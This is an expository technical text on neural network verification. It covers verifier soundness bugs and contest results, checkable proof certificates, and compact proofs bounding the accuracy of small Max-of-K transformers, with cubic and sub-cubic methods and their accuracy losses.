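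Alsmann and colleagues prove the matching upper bound with a procedure that reads all the numbers one digit at a time, starting with the least significant digit. For fixed-point numbers, the procedure stores little more than the carries, so it needs only polynomial memory. Floating-point addition is harder to handle because it first shifts the smaller number to line up its digits with those of the larger one. If the exponent has constant width, the shift is bounded by a constant and the procedure still works. Otherwise the shift can be exponentially long, and whether polynomial memory is enough is an open problem.

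Henzinger and colleagues took their result as evidence that quantised networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones. Alsmann and colleagues object that the extra difficulty comes from the richer properties. Judging by the first row of the table, the extra difficulty seems to require both richer properties and a separately specified format, since the problem remains NP-complete with bit-vector formulas alone. Real hardware uses short numbers, so the first row is the closest match to most networks in use. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that exact verification of quantised networks is feasible "without any asymptotic overhead", but this is about worst-case growth and doesn't imply that current tools handle both kinds of network equally well.

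### Verifiers with bugs

Even a method that treats arithmetic correctly can have a faulty implementation. Jia and Rinard mention reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large sets of problems. Such errors are hard to notice when the right answer is unknown. In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou returned "holds" on every problem in a set for small vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these verdicts were later found to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

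One benchmark tests verifiers on problems with known counterexamples. For each chosen image, a random permitted change was picked, and the network was trained to misclassify the changed image by a narrow margin while resisting every attack elsewhere. Problems whose counterexamples a stronger attack could find were discarded, because most verifiers try a quick attack first, and an easy counterexample would end the run before the proof code started. The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, mixed with ordinary problems so that developers can't assume every property is false. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

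The contest adopted a version of these tests. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so a verdict of "holds" probably meant a bug. The 2026 version had 60 problems, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the tests, found counterexamples to 45 and gave a faulty answer to the remaining one.

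A second set, SAT ReLU, consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas translated into networks. The correct verdicts are known, and half of the formulas have a solution, so the tests can catch both false reports of a solution and missed solutions. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, got all 100 right.

Ladner and colleagues also count every incorrect result or missing counterexample in the main part of the 2026 contest, which had 3,373 problems.

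| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest across 16 other sets |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on altered digit images, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
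| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had no errors. These counts combine false proofs with counterexamples that failed the organisers' check, which are much less dangerous than false proofs. Agate was an early version by a single developer, who reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. It got no credit for any counterexample in the contest, so this bug probably explains most of its 955 errors. NeuralSAT and nnenum are established tools, and their results on the sentence classifiers are harder to dismiss.

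A count of zero on one set doesn't prove that a tool was right, either. In 2026, ACT returned "holds" on all 200 of the image-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. Its verdicts may be correct, but Marabou's results looked just as good in 2023. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the image-transformer set, had removed nearly all the problems with findable counterexamples and warns that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

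### Stricter checks on counterexamples

Before 2026, the contest accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory verdicts could both count as correct. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and the property to verify is that inputs up to 0.5 give outputs up to 0.5. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 a tool could offer the input 0.50005 as a counterexample.

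The organisers now require the input to satisfy the stated limits exactly. They run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, on an ordinary processor, and check whether the output violates the property. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer can't be used against another tool that returned "holds". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that very close cases still depend on rounding in the organisers' program.

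### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can output a proof with a verdict of "holds", and a separate, much simpler program can then check that proof without repeating the search. In 2022, Isac, Barrett and colleagues published a verifier that produces such proofs, and Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer followed with *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*.

For example, a proof that the absolute-value network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) stays below 1.1 for x between −1 and 1 can split the range at 0. When x ≥ 0, the network gives y = x. A counterexample would need y ≥ 1.1, but the input range requires x ≤ 1, so y − x ≥ 0.1, which contradicts y = x. In the other half, y = −x and x ≥ −1 lead to a similar contradiction.

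The checker only has to confirm that the two halves cover the whole range and that the arithmetic in each is right. For a larger network, the proof lists every split and, for each final piece, a set of multipliers that make the linear conditions add up to a contradiction. Such multipliers exist whenever a linear program has no solution. The verifier can use fast, inexact arithmetic to find them, because the checker can recompute the sum with exact fractions.

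Proofs get larger as the search grows. A proof with 500,000 final pieces and 1,000 multipliers for each would contain 500 million numbers, or 4 GB at eight bytes each. Zhou and colleagues also point out that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers and can't test most others. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for every "holds" verdict as a long-term goal for the contest.

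Anyone who relies on a checker still has to trust its code, the computer it runs on, and that it reads the network and the property correctly. Until 2026 the contest's format for properties had no precise grammar, so every tool had its own parser, and the parsers differed in small ways.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about arithmetic. A proof about real numbers does not guarantee anything about a network that rounds, and in Murray's tests a formally verified certifier issued false certificates for this reason. Murray proved the theory behind his replacement certifier in Rocq, a system for computer-checked proofs, assuming some standard facts about matrices. But the certifier he ran in the experiments is a separate Python program that has not been formally proved to follow the theory.

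## Brute-force and cubic proofs of a small transformer's accuracy

Gross and colleagues worked out how a set of small transformers find the largest number in a list, and used this knowledge to prove lower bounds on their accuracy with far less computation than enumeration. Their approach depends on what the networks learned, whereas a complete verifier splits a network into cases the same way for every task. Their cubic proof uses only one fact about how the networks work. On average, it proves an accuracy of at least 95.31%, compared with a true accuracy of 99.92%.

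### The task and the networks

The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K tokens. The main experiments use K = 4, with tokens from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each training run used 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3% of those possible, and took less than an hour on one processor core.

The transformer has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP layer (the block of ordinary neurons that most transformers also contain) and 8,320 weights. It turns each token into a list of 32 numbers and adds another list that depends on the token's position. The attention head then gives each of the four tokens a score that depends on that token and the last token in the sequence. The softmax function turns these scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and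 dividing each result by their total. The head copies information from the four tokens in proportion to these weights. The last token also contributes to the output through a path that bypasses the head.

Softmax is the only nonlinear step, so anyone can multiply the network's weights together in advance and replace the whole network with five tables.

| Table | Symbol | Size | What an entry gives |
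|---|---|---|---|
| EQKE | a | 64 × 64 | Attention score that a last token gives to a token |
| EQKP | b | 64 × 4 | Attention score that a last token gives to a position |
| EVOU | V | 64 × 64 | What copying a token adds to an answer's score |
| PVOU | W | 4 × 64 | What copying from a position adds to an answer's score |
| EU | D | 64 × 64 | What the last token adds to an answer's score directly |

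The two attention tables make up the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the two copying tables make up the OV circuit. For a sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, take the rows of EQKE and EQKP for the last token t₄ and divide their entries by √32 to get a and b. The attention weight on position i and the score of answer s are then

pᵢ = exp(a(tᵢ) + b(i)) / Σⱼ exp(a(tⱼ) + b(j))

score(s) = Σᵢ pᵢ (V(tᵢ, s) + W(i, s)) + D(t₄, s)

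Gross and colleagues examined these tables in one network and confirmed the same pattern in the other 150. The networks attend to large tokens and copy them. Raising a token by 1 adds 1.236 to its attention score on average, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4 (e^1.236). The increase is nearly independent of the last token. Copying a token adds about 21.7 points more to its own output score than to the average wrong answer's. Positions hardly matter, since deleting EQKP changes the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

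Copying is unreliable for the smallest tokens, from 0 to about 6. Only 2,401 sequences, or 0.014% of the total, consist entirely of these seven tokens, so a random training set contains about 55 of them. The networks had little opportunity to learn these cases, and mistakes on them barely affect the average.

### What counts as a proof

A proof in this study combines a computation with a general argument. The computation takes a network's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. To prove a bound for a particular network, the researchers run the computation on its weights, and the record of that run completes the proof. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross explains that the computation is an ordinary program and the argument is a pen-and-paper proof, although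 a proof assistant could handle both.

The length of a proof is the amount of computation needed to check it. The written argument adds little to this, because it is much shorter than even the list of weights. The weeks a researcher spends studying the network to find the proof don't count.

Because the argument holds for all weights, the proof is valid even if the researchers misunderstood the network. In that case the computation returns a low number, perhaps 0, which is still a valid lower bound. Their understanding matters only for designing a computation that needs few operations and is likely to return a high number.

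Like most verifiers' proofs, the argument is about exact real numbers, but the program runs in floating point. To account for this, one would have to work out the most that rounding could shift the computed bound and the network's accuracy, then subtract both amounts from the bound. Gross and colleagues left this for future work.

### The brute-force proof

The simplest computation runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences and returns the share it gets right. That share is the accuracy by definition, so the general argument is trivial. Across the 151 networks, the average accuracy was 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015, so a typical network gets around 13,000 sequences wrong. Gross told Filan that one run takes a minute to a minute and a half.

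Stopping early also gives a valid lower bound on accuracy if every untested sequence counts as wrong. Running half the sequences can prove a lower bound of at most 50%, and proving one of 95.31% requires running at least 95.31% of them. A proof that uses knowledge of the network is worth the effort only if it improves on this trade-off between computation and the bound.

Gross and colleagues estimate that the brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷ floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Their formula for how this number grows is v^(k+1)kd, which gives 2³⁷ for v = 64 possible tokens, sequences of length k = 4 and internal lists of d = 32 numbers. Such formulas leave out constant factors, so the two figures need not match exactly, but here they differ by a factor of about a thousand.

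The 2⁴⁷ figure comes from the code, not the formula. The researchers ran their program on stand-ins for the real tables, which tracked each table's shape and added up the approximate number of operations. This method doesn't explain the gap. Counting the network's operations by hand gives about 2¹⁶ for one sequence, or 2⁴⁰ for all 2²⁴ sequences, which is still 128 times below the published figure. The running time also fits 2⁴⁰ better. Performing 2⁴⁷ operations in 90 seconds would take 1.6 trillion operations a second, which is a lot for an ordinary processor, and the researchers report that their models were too small to need graphics processors. The published count may therefore overstate how much computation brute force requires.

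### From mixed sequences to pure ones

The cubic proof covers most of the 16,777,216 sequences by checking a much smaller set. Let m be the largest token in a sequence. The network is right if every wrong answer s has a lower score than m. For a given s, let v(t) = V(t, s) − V(t, m), which is how much copying token t favours s over m. Define w(i) and d in the same way from the tables W and D. The lead of s over m is then

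Σᵢ pᵢ v(tᵢ) + Σᵢ pᵢ w(i) + d

and the network is right if this lead is negative for all 63 wrong answers.

Two of the three terms are easy to handle. The direct-path term d depends only on the last token and the two answers, so the program can look it up. The position term is a weighted average of four numbers, so the program can use the largest of them as an upper bound. This overstates the lead only slightly, because the entries of W are small.

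Treating the token term Σᵢ pᵢ v(tᵢ) in the same way would give an accuracy bound of 0%, because the proof would have to allow for a network that puts all its attention on the wrong token. But the tokens determine the attention weights, and the proof uses this fact to reduce every sequence to "pure" ones.

A pure sequence contains at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the last and one other. In the version the program checks, each position before the last holds either the largest token or that other token. The sequence (5, 40, 12, 9) isn't pure, because it has two other tokens, 5 and 12. Replacing the 12 with a 5, or the 5 with a 12, gives the two relevant neighbouring pure sequences, (5, 40, 5, 9) and (12, 40, 12, 9).

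The token term of the original sequence always lies between those of its two pure neighbours. To see why, write h(t) for exp(a(t)) and gᵢ for exp(b(i)), so that the attention weight on position i is proportional to gᵢh(tᵢ). The token term for (5, 40, 12, 9) is

(P + g₁h(5)v(5) + g₃h(12)v(12)) / (R + g₁h(5) + g₃h(12))

where P and R collect the contributions of the 40 and the 9, which are the same in all three sequences. For the pure neighbours, the token terms are

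(P + (g₁ + g₃)h(5)v(5)) / (R + (g₁ + g₃)h(5))

(P + (g₁ + g₃)h(12)v(12)) / (R + (g₁ + g₃)h(12))

We can multiply the numerator and denominator of the fraction for (5, 40, 5, 9) by g₁/(g₁ + g₃), and those of the fraction for (12, 40, 12, 9) by g₃/(g₁ + g₃), without changing either value. Adding the two new numerators and the two new denominators then gives exactly the fraction for (5, 40, 12, 9). When both denominators are positive, combining two fractions this way always gives a value between them, just as 1/2 and 3/4 give 4/6.

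So if a wrong answer ranks below 40 in both pure sequences, it also ranks below 40 in the mixed one. The same argument works for any number of other tokens. Gross and colleagues call this a convexity property and prove it differently, by changing one token at a time and comparing the signs of the resulting changes.

### Worst order and worst wrong answer

The pure sequence with two 12s, one 40 and a final 9 has three possible orders, but the program can find the worst by checking only two. Let g be the position factor of whichever position holds the 40. The numerator and denominator of the token term are both linear in g, and the denominator is positive, so the term either always rises or always falls as g increases. The worst order therefore puts the 40 in either the least favoured or the most favoured position. The program checks both because the argument has to hold for all possible weights,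 including those of unusual networks for which the most favoured position is worse.

This saves little with four tokens, but with 20 tokens there can be 19! (about 10¹⁷) ways to arrange the tokens before the last, and two checks are still enough.

The program also avoids comparing all 63 wrong answers with m for every pure sequence, which would make the amount of computation grow as the fourth power of v. Instead, it finds the most that any wrong answer can gain from the direct path and, separately, from copying each token. It then adds up these gains as if they all went to a single answer. It can compute most of these worst cases once and reuse them.

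There are at most v³ combinations of the largest token, the last token and the other token. For each combination, the other token can appear up to k − 1 times, and each check calculates attention weights for k positions. The remaining computation therefore grows as v³k², and the proof is called cubic because of the v³ factor. For v = 64 and k = 4, there are 178,816 pure cases to check, about one for every 94 sequences.

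### Working through (5, 40, 12, 9)

The real computation uses exact table entries, but this example uses typical figures. In (12, 40, 12, 9), the 40 is 28 steps above each 12. If every step multiplies the attention weight by 3.4, the 40 receives about 10¹⁵ times as much attention as either 12, and the 9 receives even less than the 12s. In (5, 40, 5, 9), the difference in attention between the 40 and each 5 is larger still.

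In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attending to the largest token puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of every wrong one for about 96% of sequences. Copying another token can favour a wrong answer by around 43 points, so two 12s with 10⁻¹⁵ of the attention each could add about 10⁻¹³ points. The direct path and the positions have entries of about 2.5 or less, so they would normally leave token 40 ahead. Both pure sequences pass, and the proof covers (5, 40, 12, 9) without running the network on it.

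Instead of listing the mixed sequences one at a time, the program groups them by their largest token, their last token, and the number of tokens before the last that are smaller than the largest. The group for (5, 40, 12, 9) has 40 as the largest token, 9 as the last and two smaller tokens before the last. Those two tokens can each take 40 values, and the 40 can be in any of three places, so the group contains 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences. The program checks the 40 possible values of the repeated token. If n of them pass, it adds 3n² to its count of correct sequences, so 40 checks cover all 4,800 sequences if every value passes.

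### The result and where 4.6 points go

The cubic proof gives an average bound of 0.9531 over the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, or about 190 for each pure case. By the published figures, brute force takes four million times as many operations. If brute force actually takes 2⁴⁰ operations, it takes about 33,000 times as many as the cubic proof.

Gross told Filan that this proof requires only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token. That token happens to be the largest. The proof treats everything else as an error term and doesn't use the fact that attention grows steadily with token size.

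The bound is 4.6 percentage points below the true average accuracy, which leaves about 770,000 correctly answered sequences per network unproved. Gross and colleagues don't report how much of the gap each simplification causes, but the method shows where the gap can arise.

One source is the rule that every pure neighbour must pass. Suppose that in the group with largest token 40 and last token 9, the only failure is (39, 40, 39, 9). The program then counts 3 × 39² = 4,563 sequences instead of 4,800. Only three of the 237 sequences it drops are orderings of the failed pure sequence. The other 234, such as (39, 40, 5, 9), contain a single 39, which draws less attention away from the 40 than two would, so the network may well get them right. Checking only the worst order has a similar effect, because when that order fails, the program also drops the orders that the network gets right.

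Choosing the worst wrong answer separately for each token can make even a pure sequence fail needlessly. In (39, 40, 39, 9), the 40 gets about 63% of the attention and the two 39s share 37%. Suppose copying 40 puts answer 40 ahead of 39 by 20 points but ahead of 52 by only 7, while copying 39 puts answer 39 ahead of 40 by 20 points and gives 52 no advantage over 40. Ignoring the small terms, answer 39 then trails 40 by 0.63 × 20 − 0.37 × 20, or about 5 points, and answer 52 trails by 0.63 × 7, or about 4, so the network is right. But the program combines the 7-point margin over 52 with the 20 points that 39 gains, and calculates a lead of −0.63 × 7 + 0.37 × 20, or about +3, for a wrong answer. Since it can't rule out a wrong answer, it doesn't count the sequence.

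These losses matter mostly when another token is close to the largest. In the network examined above, a smaller token can add 43 points to a wrong answer before weighting by attention. After weighting, this falls to about 13 points if the token is one below the largest, 1.1 if it is three below, and 0.3 if it is four below. Only the first exceeds the typical 7-point margin.

In 6.1% of sequences, the token one below the largest also appears. The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of all sequences unproved on average, including those the network gets wrong. Even if every unproved sequence were one of these close calls, the proof would still succeed on about 23% of them.

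The groups also make the result more useful than a single average. The program records which tokens pass in each group, so anyone can look up whether the proof covers a given sequence. They can also easily reweight the groups to recalculate the bound for a setting where some sequences are more common or more important than others. The new bound may be much lower if the setting favours sequences with close calls.

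### Longer sequences

Gross and colleagues reused the cubic proof on 604 more networks, trained on longer sequences or with more possible tokens. Brute force is infeasible for these networks, so the researchers estimated the true accuracies by sampling.

| Sequence length | Possible tokens | Accuracy | Cubic bound | Operations, brute force | Operations, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 99.92% | 95.3% | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ |
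| 5 | 64 | 99.90% (estimate) | 94.1% | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ |
| 10 | 64 | 99.88% (estimate) | 91.4% | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ |
| 10 | 128 | 99.72% (estimate) | 88.2% | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5% (estimate) | 88.4% | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ |

For sequences of 20 tokens, the researchers estimate that brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3, so Gross hugely underestimated it when he told Filan it would be comparable to training GPT-4. The cubic proof took less than two minutes. Doubling the number of possible tokens from 64 to 128 multiplied the computation it needed by eight, as expected from the v³ in the formula.

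The bound falls as sequences get longer, although the networks stay almost as accurate. A longer sequence is more likely to contain a token close to its largest, and it is less like its pure neighbours. In a typical sequence of 20, the 18 tokens besides the largest and the last are a mix of smaller ones, while in a pure neighbour all 18 are the same. If attention grows by a factor of 3.4 per step in these networks too, 18 copies of a token two below the largest would together receive 1.5 times as much attention as the largest token. A random sequence rarely contains more than one or two such tokens, but the proof counts a sequence in that group that contains even one only if the network passes the case with 18.

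## Shorter proofs of the same transformer and the accuracy they lose

The cubic proof checks combinations of three of the v possible tokens. Gross and colleagues also wrote 100 sub-cubic proofs, which check combinations of at most two tokens, so the work grows as v² instead of v³. The best of these proves an average accuracy of 70.2% for the 151 Max-of-4 networks, compared with 95.31% for the cubic proof.

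### Assuming the worst about the parts left out

Researchers often test an explanation of how a network works by ablation, which means replacing the values of the parts it leaves out with zeros or averages and checking whether the network still gives the right answers. A proof can't rely on averages, because the real values may be worse on some inputs, so it uses the most harmful values those parts could take. If the network still gives the right answer with these values, it also does with the real ones.

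This saves work because, as in the cubic proof, the program can find a worst case once and reuse it. For example, the last token adds a small amount to each answer's score through the path that bypasses the attention head. A program must check every combination of largest token, last token and answer, which is 64³ = 262,144 cases, to combine this amount exactly with the effect of copying the largest token. Alternatively, it can use a table of 64² = 4,096 entries to find the most that any last token adds to each answer, then combine these maximums with the effect of copying the largest token in another 4,096 steps.

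The drawback is that the program may score answer 12 using one last token and answer 50 using a different one. No real sequence has two last tokens, so the proof accounts for cases that can't occur.

### The "mean+diff" trick

Gross and colleagues found a way to avoid many of these impossible combinations that takes little computation. Suppose a program must compute a lower limit on f(x, y) + g(y, z) but has time to vary only two of the three variables at once. Let f be 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1. Let g be 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, plus or minus 1 depending on z. The sum is then always between 9 and 11.

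Minimising f and g separately gives 0 and −1, for a total of −1. This lower bound is valid but far too low, because it takes f from the case y = 0 and g from the case y = 1.

The trick is to move the average of g over z, written ḡ(y), into the first minimisation:

min (f + g) ≥ min (f + ḡ) + min (g − ḡ)

Here ḡ is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, so f + ḡ is always 10. The remainder g − ḡ is never below −1. The two parts therefore add up to at least 9, which is the true minimum. The program still never varied three things at once. If f also varied by 1 with x, the separate minimisation would give −2 and the trick would give 8, again the true minimum.

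The trick works well when g depends strongly on y and only weakly on z, as the direct path in these networks does. The direct path mostly favours large answers, whatever the last token is, so its average over last tokens captures most of its effect. If g depended strongly on z, the trick could give a worse limit than separate minimisation.

### Treating small tokens together

The cubic proof checks every possible value of the third token. The sub-cubic proofs instead fix a gap g and treat all tokens at least g below the largest as a single group.

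With a gap of 6, the sequence (5, 40, 12, 9) from the cubic proof qualifies because its three smaller tokens are all at most 40 − 6 = 34. The program constructs a hypothetical worst token that draws as much attention as any token from 0 to 34 and helps a wrong answer as much as any of them, even if no single token does both. If the network would still output 40, one check covers all 3 × 35² = 3,675 sequences in which the largest token is 40, the last is 9, and the other two are at most 34. The cubic proof needs 40 checks for the corresponding group of 4,800 sequences.

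A gap of 6 usually leaves a comfortable margin in attention. Attention falls by a factor of about 3.4 per step, so a token six steps below the largest gets around 1,700 times less. But the proof doesn't cover sequences that contain a token inside the gap, such as (39, 40, 5, 9), and counts them as wrong answers. If every group had the same gap g, the proof could cover at most ((65 − g)/64)⁴ of all sequences, which is 94% for a gap of 2, 72% for a gap of 6 and 32% for a gap of 17.

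The program can use a different gap for each combination of largest token, last token and number of smaller tokens. Finding good gaps may take a long time, and the most obvious search takes longer than running the network on every sequence. The search time doesn't count towards the length of the proof, which only has to list the gaps and check that each one works.

For the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the smallest gaps at which its output is correct are typically between 1 and 5. Using these gaps would leave out about 6.9% of sequences. One of the better sub-cubic proofs reaches an accuracy bound of 78.4% on this network, so about two-thirds of its loss must come from the other worst-case assumptions, which require larger gaps than necessary.

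### One dominant direction in the attention table

The third saving concerns EQKE, the 64 × 64 table of attention scores from each last token to each token. A table has rank one if every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, as in a multiplication table. Singular value decomposition writes any table as a sum of rank-one tables, ordered by size, and the singular values are their sizes. In these networks, the first singular value of EQKE is about 7,800 and the second is about 13.

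The first rank-one table shows how the network finds the largest token. Its row numbers are almost equal, so the last token hardly matters, and its column numbers rise steadily with token size. A program can extract this table without multiplying out the four matrices that make up EQKE, but it then needs a bound on the rest of EQKE.

The simplest limit uses the second singular value to show that two entries in the same row of the remainder differ by at most √2 × 13, or about 18. One step in token size changes the attention score by about 7 on the same scale (the 1.236 per step in the previous section, before division by √32). The program therefore has to allow that a token two or three steps below the largest could get as much attention as the largest, so the gaps have to be larger.

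### How much accuracy each saving costs

The table gives bounds averaged over the 151 networks. "Low-rank" means the program approximates a table by its dominant directions, and "quadratic" means the program also avoids multiplying out the matrices behind the attention table.

| Proof | Average bound | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Best sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Same, without mean+diff | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
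| Low-rank attention | 67.5% | 2²² |
| Same, singular values only | 28.4% | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct path | 63.3% | 2²¹ |
| Same, singular values only | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| Quadratic attention | 31.6% | 2²¹ |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

Even 28.3% is far more than enumeration could prove with the same computation. Running the network takes about 2¹⁶ operations per sequence, so 2²¹ operations would be enough to check only 32 of the 16,777,216 sequences.

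The bound of 0.0003% corresponds to about 57 sequences. There are 64 sequences that repeat one token four times, and the networks reliably copy all but about the seven smallest tokens, which leaves about 57. This proof therefore seems to succeed only on sequences whose four tokens are all the same, where attention makes no difference.

The best sub-cubic proof takes about one-sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof and loses 25 percentage points of accuracy. The proofs below it in the table lose more accuracy and save almost no additional operations. They are meant for larger networks, where avoiding a matrix multiplication would matter more. But they all still multiply out EVOU, the table that gives the effect of copying each token. That step takes v²d operations, where d is the network's width, so the total work grows at the same rate in every sub-cubic proof. Gross and colleagues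 could not find a way to handle this table with fewer operations.

### Other sequence lengths

They also ran the sub-cubic proofs on the 604 networks trained for longer sequences or more possible tokens.

| Sequence length | Possible tokens | Best sub-cubic | Without mean+diff | Quadratic attention and direct path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 70.2% | 34.9% | 28.3% |
| 5 | 64 | 70.5% | 40.5% | 33.5% |
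| 10 | 64 | 67.4% | 53.9% | 39.0% |
| 10 | 128 | 62.2% | 39.0% | 38.4% |
| 20 | 64 | 56.1% | 48.6% | 32.1% |

The best bound falls as sequences get longer, but less than it would if the gaps stayed the same. With 20 tokens, a gap of 6 everywhere would let the proof cover only 20% of sequences. It covers 56.1%, so the gaps must be smaller in these networks, at least when the largest token is close to 63, as it usually is in a long sequence.

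With ten tokens and 128 possible values for each, the best sub-cubic proof takes 2²⁴ operations and the cubic proof takes 2³¹, which is 128 times as many. So the sub-cubic proof's advantage grows with the vocabulary, as expected from the formulas.

The researchers could reuse the written argument unchanged, but each setting needs its own run because its networks have their own weights. A bound for sequences of four tokens does not apply to sequences of five, even if the two networks had identical token tables. The fifth token takes a share of the attention, and the network for four tokens has no weights for a fifth position.

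### Small errors that might add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is bounding the error in a product of several matrices when a program has approximated each one. EQKE is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed one or two dominant directions from each, computed the effect of those directions exactly, and were left with a product of four remainders that look like random noise.

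In the network studied most closely, two entries in the same row of this product differ by at most 1.85, about a quarter of the effect of one step in token size. But finding that number requires multiplying out the matrices, which is the computation the shorter proof is meant to avoid. Methods that need less computation give valid but larger upper bounds on this difference.

| Method | Limit on the difference | In steps of token size |
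|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row differences, after removing two directions from every matrix | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Row differences | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences at every multiplication | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

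The row-difference method works as follows. Each entry in a row of the product AB is a sum of terms, one for each entry aₖ in the corresponding row of A. Two entries in that row of the product therefore differ by at most

Σₖ |aₖ| × (largest difference between two entries in row k of B)

This takes little compute because the differences in B are the same for every row of A. It is pessimistic because it assumes that all the terms have the same sign, while in noise most of them cancel.

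Applying the method at every multiplication gives the quadratic proofs. An allowance of 14 steps raises the required gaps to 15 or more, and requiring a gap of 17 everywhere would cover 32% of sequences, close to the 31.6% that the quadratic attention proof achieves. With an allowance of 390 steps, no gap is large enough, because the largest and smallest tokens are only 63 steps apart. The bound is vacuous, even though the real error would hardly ever change an answer.

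The last row of the table also shows why this gets worse in larger networks. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norms of the four matrices multiply to 1,932, but the norm of their product is about 12, so the easily computed limit is about 160 times too high. For random matrices of width 32, each multiplication should loosen the limit by a factor of about √32, and three multiplications should loosen it by a factor of 181. In a network of width 4,096, every multiplication would loosen it by a factor of 64.

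The remainders have some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the remainders' entries with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the real value of 1.85 is unusually high. The errors are also larger for larger tokens. The researchers suspect that training did little to reduce the noise for these tokens because large maximum tokens usually have more space below them.

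They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, no amount of further study would give a short proof with a useful bound. The remaining option would be to estimate the typical error, which gives up the certainty of a proof.

### The same obstacle in language models

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up with Gross as a co-author, tries to remove a different bottleneck, the need to write a new proof by hand for every kind of model and task. It starts from a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe a model's internal values in many layers at once as a sum of a few features. In principle, one general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes.

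Let ε be the largest possible distance between a layer's real values and the crosscoder's description of them. If the next layer can stretch distances by a factor of at most K, then

new ε ≤ K × old ε + the error that the next layer adds

If K were 2 in every layer, ten layers could multiply an early error by about 1,000. The procedure gives non-vacuous bounds within a single layer of ordinary neurons, but its bounds for whole models are vacuous, even for the small story-writing model used in the main experiments.

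The follow-up trains crosscoders to reduce this error. The proof keeps only the largest feature at each neuron and counts all the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounts for about 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed the model's values almost as well. The error terms are smaller as a result, but still too large to give a useful bound on the whole model.

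Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the same kind of gap in networks trained to imitate parts of GPT-2, an early language model, in a form that people can interpret. They computed limits on how far each imitation could depart from the original when synonyms replace words in a sentence. A neural network verifier gives an upper limit on the largest departure, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit.

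Both limits rise in the later layers. Here the explanations themselves get worse, whereas in the Max-of-4 networks the real errors are tiny and only the proved limits are large. Retraining one of the imitations with the verifier's limit as part of the objective reduced that limit by about 90%. Ladner and Althoff checked each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so their results don't include errors that build up from one layer to the next.

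### Do shorter proofs require understanding?

Gross and colleagues argue that shorter proofs both require and provide an understanding of the network. To test this, they count a proof's unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs a score for each of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof assumes that the network consists of the five tables described earlier, which have 12,800 entries, or about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹³ dimensions unexplained.

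Across these three kinds of proof, those with fewer unexplained dimensions are shorter. This is weak evidence for the claim, because the measure was designed to count what a proof must check case by case, and checking fewer cases takes less work. The pattern is hard to see among the sub-cubic proofs. The low-rank attention proof leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the low-rank direct-path proof (2¹² against 2¹³) but takes more operations (2²² against 2²¹), although the published figures are rounded to powers of two.

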